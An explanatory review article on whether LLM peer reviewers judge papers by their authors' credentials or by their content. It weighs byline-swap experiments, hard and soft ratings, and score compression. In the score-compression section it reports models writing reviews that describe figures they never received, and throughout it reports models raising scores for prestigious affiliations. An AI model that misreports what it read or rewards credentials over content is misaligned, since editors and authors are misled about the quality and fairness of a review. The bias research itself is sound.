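# Do Language Models Judge Research by Its Authors' Credentials or by Its Content?

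## What it means to judge research by credentials, and how far people do it

In peer review, other researchers assess a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of that work. An LLM reviewer is an LLM asked to score a research paper, criticise it or recommend a decision on it.

Suppose an editor sends an LLM reviewer two copies of a manuscript that differ only in the affiliation on the title page, and the copy from Stanford gets a higher score than the copy from a little-known college. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that attached different author descriptions to the same 600 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 rated the papers about half a point higher, on a scale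 from 0 to 10, when the description was of a famous senior researcher than when it was of a little-published one.

A credential cue is any information about who produced or published a work, such as a name, institution, career stage, publication record or journal. The content of the work is its claims, methods, evidence and reasoning. Presentation is how the content is worded and laid out, including tone, hedging, length and formatting. It can change while the content stays the same, as when two abstracts report the same experiment, one boldly and one cautiously. A byline swap gives the same text to the same reviewer under different author names or affiliations. The prestige effect is how much the judgment changes when the cue is more prestigious.

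Journals and conferences differ in whether they show reviewers credential cues. In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors do not know who reviewed them. In double-blind review, neither side knows the other's identity. Snodgrass's survey of the older literature, *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, gives the usual argument that hiding names is fairer and produces better reviews. Opponents reply that it has little effect, burdens the people who run the process and makes it harder for reviewers to judge a paper comprehensively.

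### Sensitivity to credentials and sensitivity to content

Arguments about LLM reviewers often conflate two questions: whether the judgment changes when only the credentials change, and whether it changes when only the content changes. Answering one does not answer the other. A reviewer who adds a point for Stanford may still catch every error in the paper, while a program that gave every manuscript a 6 would show no prestige effect but would be useless, because it would score sound and broken papers alike. A byline swap therefore needs a companion test that holds the byline fixed and alters the content, for instance by inserting a planted flaw, a deliberate error that a competent reviewer ought to find or at least mark down.

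Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, tested the effects of both content and credentials on the same four models, all since replaced: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In one experiment, the models scored 1,220 economics papers without author names, and the scores fell steadily from papers in top journals to papers in low-ranked ones. In the other, the researchers varied the author and institution on a smaller set of papers, and at least three of the four models gave higher ratings to papers with elite affiliations. These models seem to have responded to both content and credentials. The evidence on content is weaker because the experiment compared different papers, so polish may explain some of the difference in scores. It also used journal rank as the measure of quality. Most economics journals review single-blind,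 so the authors' standing may already have influenced where each paper was published.

### How far names sway human reviewers

Snodgrass recounts a study by Zuckerman and the sociologist Robert Merton, which found that *The Physical Review* accepted 91% of papers from leading physics departments and 72% of those from other universities between 1948 and 1956. Either favouritism or better papers would produce such a gap, so experiments are needed to separate the two explanations.

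In 1982, the psychologists Peters and Ceci tried to separate the effect of credentials from that of content. They took twelve articles by authors at prestigious American departments, put invented names and institutions on them, and resubmitted each to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The journals recognized three of the articles and rejected eight of the other nine, in many cases citing serious methodological flaws. This famous result is hard to interpret because nobody resubmitted the articles under their original names for comparison. Peer review is also inconsistent, so some of the eight would probably have been rejected even under their original names. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites an experiment at the machine-learning conference NIPS which implied that a committee choosing a second time would accept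 only 38 to 64% of the papers accepted the first time.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had the comparison that Peters and Ceci lacked. Their manuscript was a real finance paper, not yet public, by two members of the team: Vernon L. Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the institution stayed constant, and since both had written the paper, either name on the title page was true. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review it, and 534 sent in reports. The cleanest comparison rests on the 313 reviewers whose invitation had named no author. They then received a manuscript showing Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither, and made these recommendations:

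| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Smith's name also raised scores on specific questions that a reader could have answered from the manuscript alone, such as whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

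The author's name also affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. Of those who answered an invitation, 38.5% agreed when it named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed knowing that the author was Inoua were milder judges, enough that Inoua's disadvantage against full anonymity was no longer statistically significant. This self-selection does not arise with an LLM reviewer, which reviews whatever it is given. The difference between 22.6 and 65.4 should also not be treated as a typical human prestige effect, because the experiment used only one paper and about the widest gap in fame that a research team could contain, and the reviewers had consented to take part in a study, though without knowing its design. The experiment also did not establish how good the paper was, so it cannot distinguish undue kindness to Smith from undue harshness to Inoua.

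Tomkins and colleagues studied a more ordinary case, the papers submitted to WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors and two who could not. Seeing the authors multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from top universities and by 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a paper had a 50% chance of a positive recommendation from a blind reviewer, these multipliers would raise it to roughly 62, 61 and 68%, respectively. One weakness of the study is that reviewers' bids for papers influenced which ones they were assigned. Reviewers who could see the authors bid for fewer papers and favoured top institutions, so part of the effect may come from papers going to reviewers who already admired an author's earlier work.

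In the oldest large experiment, the *American Economic Review* hid authors' names on every other paper it received for two years. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports that referees were more critical and acceptance rates lower when names were hidden. Authors at the top-ranked universities, and those at colleges and low-ranked universities, fared about the same either way. Hiding names hurt authors just below the top and those outside academia, and for some groups the acceptance rate fell by more than seven percentage points. These results fit poorly with the simple idea that visible names help the most famous authors at everyone else's expense. Snodgrass plausibly suggests that the affected papers were borderline cases, where editors have to use the most judgment.

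Data from 2026 also point to the borderline. Most big AI conferences review double-blind, but in November 2025 a bug in OpenReview, the platform that many of them use, exposed authors and reviewers to each other and set off calls to drop anonymity. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know what open review would do to ratings, and they started from a small model. Let π stand for an author's reputation, and q(π) for the average quality of papers by authors of that reputation. If reviewers defer to reputation with strength γ, the expected rating of a paper is

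- q(π) + γ × (the average reputation of all submitters), when the reviewer cannot see the author;
- q(π) + γπ, when the reviewer can.

Ratings may rise with reputation under both systems simply because well-regarded authors write better papers. Only γ, which measures how much more steeply ratings rise with reputation under open review, counts as deference. The model also implies that open review raises ratings for authors with above-average reputations and lowers them for authors with below-average reputations by the same total amount.

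To estimate γ, they divided submissions to ICLR 2026 by whether a preprint was public before review began, which would let reviewers look up the authors. When prestige was averaged over a paper's authors, each step up a ten-tier scale of institutional prestige was associated with a rating 0.071 points higher for papers with a preprint and 0.050 points higher for those without, a significant difference (p = 0.008). The difference was not significant when only the first author's institution was used (p = 0.306). Over the full range of prestige, deference accounted for between 0.06 and 0.19 points on the ten-point rating scale and was concentrated among papers near the acceptance line.

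Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is not causal. They call their estimate an upper bound because authors who post preprints come from more prestigious institutions to begin with. It may not be an upper bound, however, because many reviewers will never have looked for the preprint, which would shrink the measured gap. AI-written reviews also complicate using this conference as a record of human behaviour. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) cites a detector's estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full.

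*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) followed 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference, each reviewed by two blind and two non-blind reviewers. Reviewers who saw the names scored students' papers nearly a quarter of a standard deviation below other papers. Blinding shrank that gap by more than 60%, and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%. Most of the institutional gap remained, which suggests that it came from the text. Blind scores predicted citations and publication five years later as well as non-blind scores did, even though reviewers had only an abstract and a two-page summary, and names should be most useful when there is little else to read. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, likewise found that ratings from the two systems predicted eventual publication about equally well, but only 40%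 of the top-rated submissions were the same under both, partly because of noise in the ratings.

The main counter-evidence comes from Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract, and varied only the university and country of its authors. Any average effect on the 16-point scale was unlikely to exceed about 0.3 points in either direction. Two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the less prestigious university. Nielsen and colleagues note that an online survey with nothing at stake may understate bias in real review. Still, the result is compatible with *Nobel and novice*, because an affiliation above an abstract is a much weaker cue than a Nobel laureate's name, and the finance experiment never varied the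 affiliation. A fair comparison between an LLM reviewer and human reviewers therefore has to use the same cue as well as the same task.

### LLM reviewers already in use

Conferences and journals have begun using LLMs in peer review before this question is settled. ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 submissions, ran a randomised trial in which people reviewed the papers and an LLM commented on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that the system sent feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, about an hour after the reviewer submitted each one. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could read the feedback, the reviewer could ignore it, and it played no part in acceptance decisions. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of reviewers revised their text in response, and the revised reviews grew by 80 words.

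The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) gave every main-track submission one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Because the survey measured how useful people found the reviews, it cannot show whether a different byline would have changed them. The International Conference on Machine Learning has since run a randomised experiment on LLM use by its own reviewers.

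Economics journals are using AI more narrowly. In August 2026 the American Economic Association told its members that its journals would use Refine, a commercial AI tool that looks for technical mistakes. *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* (Rousseau, 2026) limits its use to papers that have been invited to revise and resubmit, or are under serious consideration for an invitation, and rules out using it to assess importance or to screen submissions in bulk. The Econometric Society also has a partnership with Refine, according to a company post cited in *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026).

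Much of the use of AI in peer review is not part of any official system. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of reviewers said they use AI when reviewing. Rules vary even within a single field. Lu and colleagues note that the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft their reports with AI, while *Contemporary Accounting Research* forbids reviewers to use it. At a single-blind journal, a referee who uploads the whole manuscript to a chatbot also gives it the title page, which shows the authors' names and affiliations.

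## The case that credentials sway language models

The best evidence that credentials sway LLM reviewers comes from an experiment that swaps the byline on a paper and has the same model review it again. Researchers can't properly run this experiment on people, because a referee who has read a paper under one name cannot read it afresh under another. Huber and colleagues therefore needed hundreds of reviewers to test a single manuscript. A language model keeps no memory of a paper between separate sessions, so researchers can repeat the swap as often as they like.

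Five studies tested seventeen models in total, and all five conclude that authors' credentials affect how models judge research, though other tests have found little or no effect. The models date from late 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Famous names

Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, ran the earliest of the five studies. They had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o review 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with the authors' names and affiliations placed between the title and the abstract. They then replaced the affiliations with those of four leading universities (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Oxford) or four companies (Google Research, Microsoft Research, Meta and OpenAI). In another version they replaced the authors with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.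 The share of papers rated positively (at least 6 out of 10) rose from 36.8% to 40.8% with the universities, 41.6% with the companies and 41.2% with the Turing Award winners.

Those increases amount to between 20 and 24 papers out of 500. If each condition had used different papers, a four-point gap would be about 1.3 standard errors, which happens fairly often by chance. The study used the same papers in each condition, which makes the comparison more precise, but Ye and colleagues give no margin of error for the percentages. GPT-4o also wrote only comments, which a second model, trained on real reviews, converted into scores. GPT-4o tended to write about every paper in much the same tone, and its comments translated into an average score of about 5.3, so a slightly warmer phrase could have raised a paper's score to 6. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that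 authors' names might matter.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a much larger test in economics, and *Economica* published a version of it in 2026. They took three papers from each of 110 journals and made 27 versions of each paper, with one anonymous, six listing different universities and twenty listing different authors. Ten of the authors were the five top-ranked men and five top-ranked women in RePEc, a database that ranks economists. The other ten were randomly generated names with no affiliation. Each of the four models scored all 8,910 versions once, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is), as if refereeing for one of the top five economics journals. The table gives the change in score relative to the anonymous version. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

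| Byline | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous man | +0.393 | (+0.026) | +0.401 | +0.230 |
| Famous woman | +0.289 | (−0.039) | +0.347 | +0.181 |
| Random man's name | +0.085 | (−0.053) | (+0.014) | (+0.029) |
| Random woman's name | +0.103 | −0.081 | (+0.029) | (+0.040) |
| MIT | +0.221 | +0.115 | +0.118 | +0.109 |
| Harvard | +0.242 | (+0.082) | +0.118 | +0.179 |
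| London School of Economics | +0.145 | (−0.012) | (+0.055) | +0.070 |
| University of Cape Town | (+0.052) | (−0.061) | (−0.045) | (+0.030) |
| Nanyang Technological University | (+0.033) | (+0.033) | (−0.045) | +0.070 |
| Chulalongkorn University | (+0.030) | −0.148 | −0.082 | (−0.015) |

A famous man's name raised a paper's score by 0.39 points, more than the difference between a middling journal and a leading one. In the same regression, GPT-4o mini scored papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th about 0.30 points below papers from the top 25.

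Papers with random names are a better comparison than anonymous papers, however, because GPT-4o mini gave slightly higher scores to papers with any name at all. This increase appears in the estimates of Pataranutaporn and colleagues, although they describe random names as making no difference. Subtracting it leaves about 0.31 points for a famous man and 0.19 for a famous woman. With Gemma and LLaMA, random names had no detectable effect, so nearly all of the increase from famous names seems to come from fame.

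Three of the models also scored the same papers lower under famous women's names than under famous men's. That may be a gender penalty, but the five top-ranked women may instead be less well known than the five top-ranked men. In those three models, papers under random women's names scored no lower than those under random men's.

The study's main weakness is that it compares only prominent economists with randomly generated, unknown ones. Most real submissions come from economists with a university post and a modest record, and the unknown ones had neither. An earlier version of the study included lesser-known economists, and prominent ones still scored higher. LLaMA's smaller response to fame is weak evidence that it was fairer than other models, because it had almost no room to raise scores. It gave anonymous papers an average of 5.72 out of 6 in the companion experiment on journal quality.

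### Universities, seniority and publication records

Claude 3.5 Haiku's results show why testing a single cue can mislead. The model scored the same papers 0.26 points higher when they were attributed to MIT rather than to Chulalongkorn, a leading university in Thailand. That was the widest gap between those two universities in any of the four models. The boost for Harvard was smaller and was significant only at the 10% level. Famous names made no measurable difference to the model's scores, so a test of names alone might have led someone to conclude that it was unbiased.

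Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of university affiliation more thoroughly in *Justice in Judgment*, which was published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They used 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over 21 subfields. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 reviewed each paper under sixteen affiliations, eight higher-ranked (including MIT, ETH Zurich and Tsinghua) and eight lower-ranked (including Savannah State, Rostock and Lagos). Each affiliation appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, which gave 256 comparisons between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked university for every paper.

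Most comparisons ended in a tie, but when the scores differed, the stronger university usually won. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored accepted papers higher under the stronger university in 15.3% of comparisons and under the weaker one in 6.2%. The stronger group won more often in all nine models, for both accepted and rejected papers. In every model, each of the eight stronger universities also won a larger share of its comparisons than any of the eight weaker ones, which a few idiosyncratic reactions to particular universities would not explain.

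The author names matched the country of the university, so a paper from Lagos had a Nigerian author and a paper from Cambridge had a British one. This mixes prestige with nationality to some degree, but nationality cannot explain all of the difference in rankings. Savannah State, in the US state of Georgia, had the same two author names as MIT and Carnegie Mellon and still finished last of the sixteen in five of the nine models.

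Publication records and seniority also affected scores. The researchers compared an author with 100 papers in top venues to an author with none, and a senior principal investigator to an undergraduate. GPT-4o mini gave the prolific author a higher score on 34.9 to 52.4% of papers, depending on the university and on whether ICLR had accepted the paper, and almost never did the reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored the senior author higher on 40 to 48% of papers and the undergraduate higher on 2 to 6%. Llama 3.1 70B responded much less to seniority, scoring the senior author higher on at most 9.5% of papers. Gender effects were smaller, and their direction varied by model.

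These cues are much cruder than anything on a normal title page, which does not state that the author has 100 top publications or none. They are more relevant to an LLM reviewer that can search the web, since it could find the author's publication record.

### Hard and soft ratings

So far the comparisons have used what Macharla Vasu and colleagues call hard ratings. A hard rating is the whole number that the model gives when it always chooses its most probable output. Before choosing, however, a model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the researchers used those probabilities to calculate a second measure. They kept the comments that the model had written for a given byline, and then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

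soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

P(6) is the probability that the model gives the paper a 6. Suppose that under a Cambridge byline a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to a 5, 0.70 to a 6 and 0.20 to a 7. The hard rating is 6 and the soft rating is 6.10. Under a Rostock byline the probabilities are 0.11, 0.70 and 0.19. The hard rating is still 6, but the soft rating is 6.08, so Cambridge wins the soft comparison and ties the hard one.

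The table shows how often the stronger and the weaker university won each kind of comparison on accepted papers, with ties making up the rest. The study has no soft ratings for Gemini or GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Hard: stronger / weaker | Soft: stronger / weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.6% / 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% / 2.0% | 52.1% / 35.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% / 9.5% | 52.8% / 44.5% |
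| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% | 65.3% / 29.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% / 9.4% | 53.0% / 44.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% | 49.8% / 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% | 56.8% / 27.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% / 6.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% | – |

Ministral 8B has the largest contrast between hard and soft ratings. Its hard ratings tied in 94.2% of comparisons, so affiliation seemed to make almost no difference, but its soft ratings favoured the stronger university more than two and a half times as often as the weaker one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias. They suggest that post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves, may have made the final scores look neutral without removing the bias.

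Rounding is a simpler explanation, because a whole-number score hides any shift too small to reach the next number, whatever its cause. Showing that post-training masks a preference would require comparing models before and after post-training, which the researchers did not do.

Counting wins also leaves out their size, because a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of a full point. The 68.6% shows that the byline moved Ministral's ratings in a consistent direction, but not by how much. The hard ratings allow a rough estimate. If every hard win was by one point, Ministral's net advantage of 2.8 wins per 100 comparisons is an average of 0.03 points on the ten-point scale, and the equivalent for Gemini is 0.18. Some wins were by two points, so both estimates may be a little low.

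A soft gap doesn't matter to an author who gets a 6 either way. But people rarely use chatbots in the way that produces hard ratings. A chatbot normally picks its answer at random, weighted by probability, so it may give the same paper a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow. For a given set of comments, many such scores average out to the soft rating. The gap would therefore show up in the scores authors receive over thousands of submissions, or if a conference averaged several runs or ranked papers by soft rating. In those cases it is a real disadvantage, though probably a very small one for a model like Ministral.

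### From scores to decisions

Small differences in scores matter most when they change decisions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for each model using ICLR 2025's acceptance rate of 31.7% and the scores the model gave without a byline. They counted how many decisions changed when they added a byline. With QwQ 32B, adding a stronger university turned 21.4% of rejected papers into acceptances, and adding a weaker university did the same for 17.5%. Most of these changes came from adding a byline of any kind, and perhaps from the ordinary instability of a model's scores when the prompt changes.

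The prestige effect is the difference between the two figures. In the four models for which the study reports changed decisions, it always favoured the stronger university and ranged from 2.4 to 7.1 percentage points, or three to nine papers in each group of 126. These four had the fewest tied scores of the nine models, so the effect on decisions was probably smaller in the other five.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, studied rejections directly, and their conclusions changed considerably between versions. They took ten papers published in early 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and reworded the titles and abstracts so that GPT-4o mini no longer recognised the authors. They then paired each paper with every combination of 40 invented names and four American universities, two elite and two less prestigious ones nearby. The model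 answered five prompts. As an editor, it scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a specialist reviewer, it scored the paper, wrote comments and decided whether to recommend rejection. They ran every combination 50 times per prompt and added 500 blinded trials per prompt, which produced 402,500 responses in total.

The September 2025 version focused on rejection, reporting that revealing the author cut the reviewer's rejection recommendations by about 25% and that authors at less prestigious universities faced a clear rejection penalty. The August 2026 revision is more cautious. Its most robust result is that GPT-4o mini, acting as editor, scored papers from less prestigious universities about 1% lower (81.7 instead of 82.5). This gap remained significant in the physical, biological and social sciences after correction for the number of statistical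 tests. The analysis by field involved 65 tests, so without correction, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be about 96% if no effects were real and the tests were independent. As reviewer, the model scored papers from less prestigious universities about 0.6% lower overall, but within fields, only the result for the physical sciences remained significant after correction.

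The evidence on rejection is much weaker. A less prestigious university raised the rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, with a p-value of 0.045, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold. Almost all of the increase came from biology, where the estimate was 1.6 points, while estimates for the other fields were close to zero. Three of the ten papers were in biology, so an increase of 1.6 points there is enough to produce the overall increase of 0.5 points. The result therefore depends almost entirely on three papers, even though the study collected 80,000 responses. More repetitions would measure the model's reaction to those three papers more precisely, but they would not show how it reacts to other papers.

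The claim about revealing authors' names has a similar problem. The rejection rate was 8.2% in the blinded trials and 6.7% in the trials that showed names, but the difference is not significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.218), because 500 blinded trials are too few to measure such a small difference. The study's regression reports a significant effect with a standard error of 0.35 points, but sampling error in the blinded rate alone is about 1.2 points. The regression's standard error is probably this small because it groups trials by author name, and the blinded trials have no names to divide them.

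One difference in rejection rates remained significant after correction. The gap between women and men was 1.6 points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the elite ones. Howell and colleagues found no significant penalty for women within either group of universities after correction.

They also expect larger effects on weaker manuscripts, though they did not test this. The expectation is plausible because PNAS had already accepted all ten papers, and a byline will rarely change the decision on a paper far from the acceptance threshold.

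### Why a byline would change a score

The models' comments are the most direct evidence that affiliation entered into their assessments. In reviews quoted by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, QwQ 32B wrote of one paper, "The authors are from CMU, which is a good sign," and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". The models had been asked only about novelty, rigour, experiments and clarity. Sometimes a review included an attempt at restraint. QwQ noted that a Savannah State affiliation should not affect its review, but then gave the paper a lower score than it had received under Tsinghua. In a few cases the adjustment favoured the less prestigious affiliation. QwQ suggested that one Savannah State paper might be the authors' first submission to a top venue, and scored it 8, against 7 under MIT.

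The researchers picked these excerpts as illustrations, so the excerpts do not show how common such reasoning is. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its score. Still, the excerpts make it harder to dismiss the gaps as an accident of wording.

Howell and colleagues also looked for underlying assumptions by asking a model to invent careers. For each of the 1,600 combinations of name, university and field in their experiment, the model generated five CVs, or 8,000 in total. Each CV started with a doctoral university, graduation year, academic rank, tenure status and number of publications, followed by citation figures and then a list of publications with journals and first-year citations. Authors at the elite universities averaged 39 publications, compared with 15 for the others. They were also far more likely to have tenure, whereas in American data tenure is more common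 at less research-intensive institutions. The argument is that if a model associates famous universities with more and better work, it may apply that association when it judges a paper.

This probe has two design problems. GPT-4.1 nano wrote the CVs, while GPT-4o mini did the reviewing. The CV prompt also told the model whether each university was prestigious, gave the author's gender and race, and asked for a realistic career. A model that gives an author at a prestigious university more publications may only be following the instructions.

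The gender results also suggest that assumptions about careers need not carry over into judgments of papers, even allowing for the different models used in the two experiments. In the CVs, the model described 54.6% of men and 31.1% of women as tenured, a wider gap than the 53.7% and 40.8% in national data. Yet gender made almost no difference to the scores in the reviewing experiment, where the average penalty for women never exceeded 0.2%. The CVs show that a model can associate prestige with productivity, but not that this association caused the lower scores.

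Howell and colleagues offer another explanation for the contrast between prestige and gender. Developers train models not to discriminate by sex or race, which may have shrunk or even reversed those effects, while nothing comparable has corrected for university prestige. This explanation fits both their results and those of Macharla Vasu and colleagues. However, it is hard to reconcile with the theory of hidden bias, which assumes that training did suppress the visible preference for prestigious universities. Neither study can show which explanation is right, since both tested only finished models.

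### Invented CVs and the lowest-scored abstracts

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) separated information given in the prompt from fame the model had already learned about. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. Each model scored every abstract on ten criteria.

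Two of the experiments used the same 500 abstracts. In the baseline, the model scored each abstract after seeing it with its title and the first author's real name. It then scored the abstract again with an invented CV attached, which was impressive in one experiment and unimpressive in the other. A third experiment randomly assigned the names of 100 famous researchers, twenty in each field, to 1,000 abstracts, with ten abstracts per name. Sajeva and Merialdo conclude that author information changed the scores systematically in all five fields, and that it affected the smaller models less than the larger ones.

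They looked for the effect by checking whether scores rose among the lowest-scored tenth of abstracts and fell among the highest-scored tenth. But regression to the mean can produce that pattern even if credentials have no influence. An abstract lands in the lowest tenth partly because the model rates it poorly and partly because something about that particular prompt happened to lower its score. Any change to the prompt tends to remove the second cause, so the score goes up. For the same reason, scores in the highest tenth tend to go down.

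A simple model shows how large this can be. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores that a set of abstracts gets under two equally uninformative prompts, and assume that both prompts give the same average and spread. An abstract with baseline score b should then change, on average, by

(1 − ρ) × (overall average − b)

If the overall average is 7, the lowest tenth averages 5 and ρ is 0.8, the lowest tenth would rise by 0.4 points when the prompt changed, even without any prestige effect. If the highest tenth averaged 8.5, it would fall by 0.3.

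Sajeva and Merialdo ran every experiment twice with the models' randomness turned off and got identical scores, which rules out random variation between runs of the same prompt. But adding a CV changes the prompt, and a page of neutral text might have moved the scores just as much. They didn't test this with a neutral CV or an irrelevant passage of similar length.

Their data may still allow a good test. The impressive and unimpressive CVs were paired with the same 500 abstracts, so one can take the tenth that scored lowest at baseline and compare their scores under the two CV conditions. If the CVs are similar in length and format, regression to the mean should affect both conditions equally, and any remaining difference would come from the CVs' content. Comparing the averages over all 500 abstracts would also work, since it involves no selection. Sajeva and Merialdo have published all the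 scores, so anyone can run these comparisons.

Their finding about small models needs a similar check. A model that gives nearly every abstract the same score has no extreme scores to regress toward the mean, so it will look resistant to credentials even if it merely fails to distinguish strong abstracts from weak ones.

### What the five studies establish together

GPT-4o mini took part in three of the five studies, which makes it possible to see how much the result depends on the test. The gap between a more and a less prestigious university was

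- about 4% of the width of the scale for Pataranutaporn and colleagues, comparing MIT with Chulalongkorn;
- about 1% for Macharla Vasu and colleagues, if each win was by one point;
- between 0.4 and 0.8% for Howell and colleagues.

All three gaps favour the more prestigious university, but the largest is about ten times the smallest. The papers, instructions and universities all differed, so the gaps don't give a single measure of GPT-4o mini's bias. Fame had a larger effect than any of these affiliations: a famous male economist's name raised ratings by about 6% of the scale compared with a random man's name.

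The case for a prestige effect in these models is strong, and it rests mainly on the two studies with many papers and several models. Both compared strong and weak credentials on identical texts, so differences in paper quality cannot explain the gaps. They used different fields and scales, and both found that elite universities helped in every model tested. The other three studies add less because the percentages from Ye and colleagues are too imprecise, Howell and colleagues used only ten papers, and the analysis by Sajeva and Merialdo lacks a necessary control.

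The average effect of a university was small in all of these studies, and it would not change the outcome for most papers. Supporters of this view can reply that peer review turns scores into yes-or-no decisions, and that many papers are close enough to the threshold that a small effect could matter. A conference that used one model for every submission would also apply the same bias to all of them, whereas human reviewers differ in whom they admire. This argument is reasonable, but none of the five studies gave the same papers to human reviewers, so they cannot show whether an LLM reviewer would make peer review more or less deferential.

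It is also uncertain how far the results apply to current models. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues found a half-point gap with Claude Opus 5, which is 5% of their scale and close to the effect of fame on GPT-4o mini. They used a strong cue, but their result is a reason to doubt that newer models are free of the problem.

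## The case that the effect is small, unstable or absent

Some tests have found that credentials make almost no difference. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, which were too recent for either model to have seen in training. Each model reviewed every paper with the authors removed, with affiliations at highly ranked institutions, and with invented affiliations that sounded like small institutions. It did this from the text alone and again with the figures included, three times each. Together with a set of papers containing planted flaws, the experiment produced 9,900 reviews. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were almost identical:

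| Model | No identity | Elite affiliation | Low-prestige affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Prestige might also make a reviewer less suspicious, and comparing scores could miss this. Alharbi tested for it by planting 145 flaws in 55 of the papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. The models found 12.1% of the flaws, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to check claims against the tables and figures. Affiliation made no significant difference. Compared with anonymous papers, the odds of finding a flaw were 1.09 times as high under elite affiliations (p = 0.19) and 1.04 times as high under low-prestige ones (p = 0.49).

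These results make a large prestige effect unlikely in the two models, but they don't rule out a small one. In both models, elite affiliations scored slightly higher than low-prestige ones, by 0.06 and 0.05 points, or about 0.6% of the width of the scale. Alharbi gives no margin of error for these differences. Howell and colleagues found gaps of 0.4 to 0.8% with GPT-4o mini and treated them as evidence that prestige matters.

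### Score compression

The authors' affiliations barely affected these two models' scores, but the quality of the papers barely affected them either. Human reviewers had given average scores of 3.4 to the clear rejections in Alharbi's sample, 5.4 to the borderline papers and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. When scoring the anonymous text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2, a pattern known as score compression.

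Other results suggest that the models were not reading closely. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received. Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor and decide on each paper after seeing the reviews and the manuscript. Its decisions agreed with ICLR's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule of accepting any paper with an average score of at least 6. When average scores are above 7, that rule accepts nearly everything.

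Compression can also make a prestige effect look less important than it is. If a model's scores barely vary, even a small boost may move a paper past many others. A rough way to allow for this is to compare the effect of the byline with the effect of quality:

relative weight of the byline = (score under an elite byline − score under an obscure one) ÷ (score of strong papers − score of weak papers)

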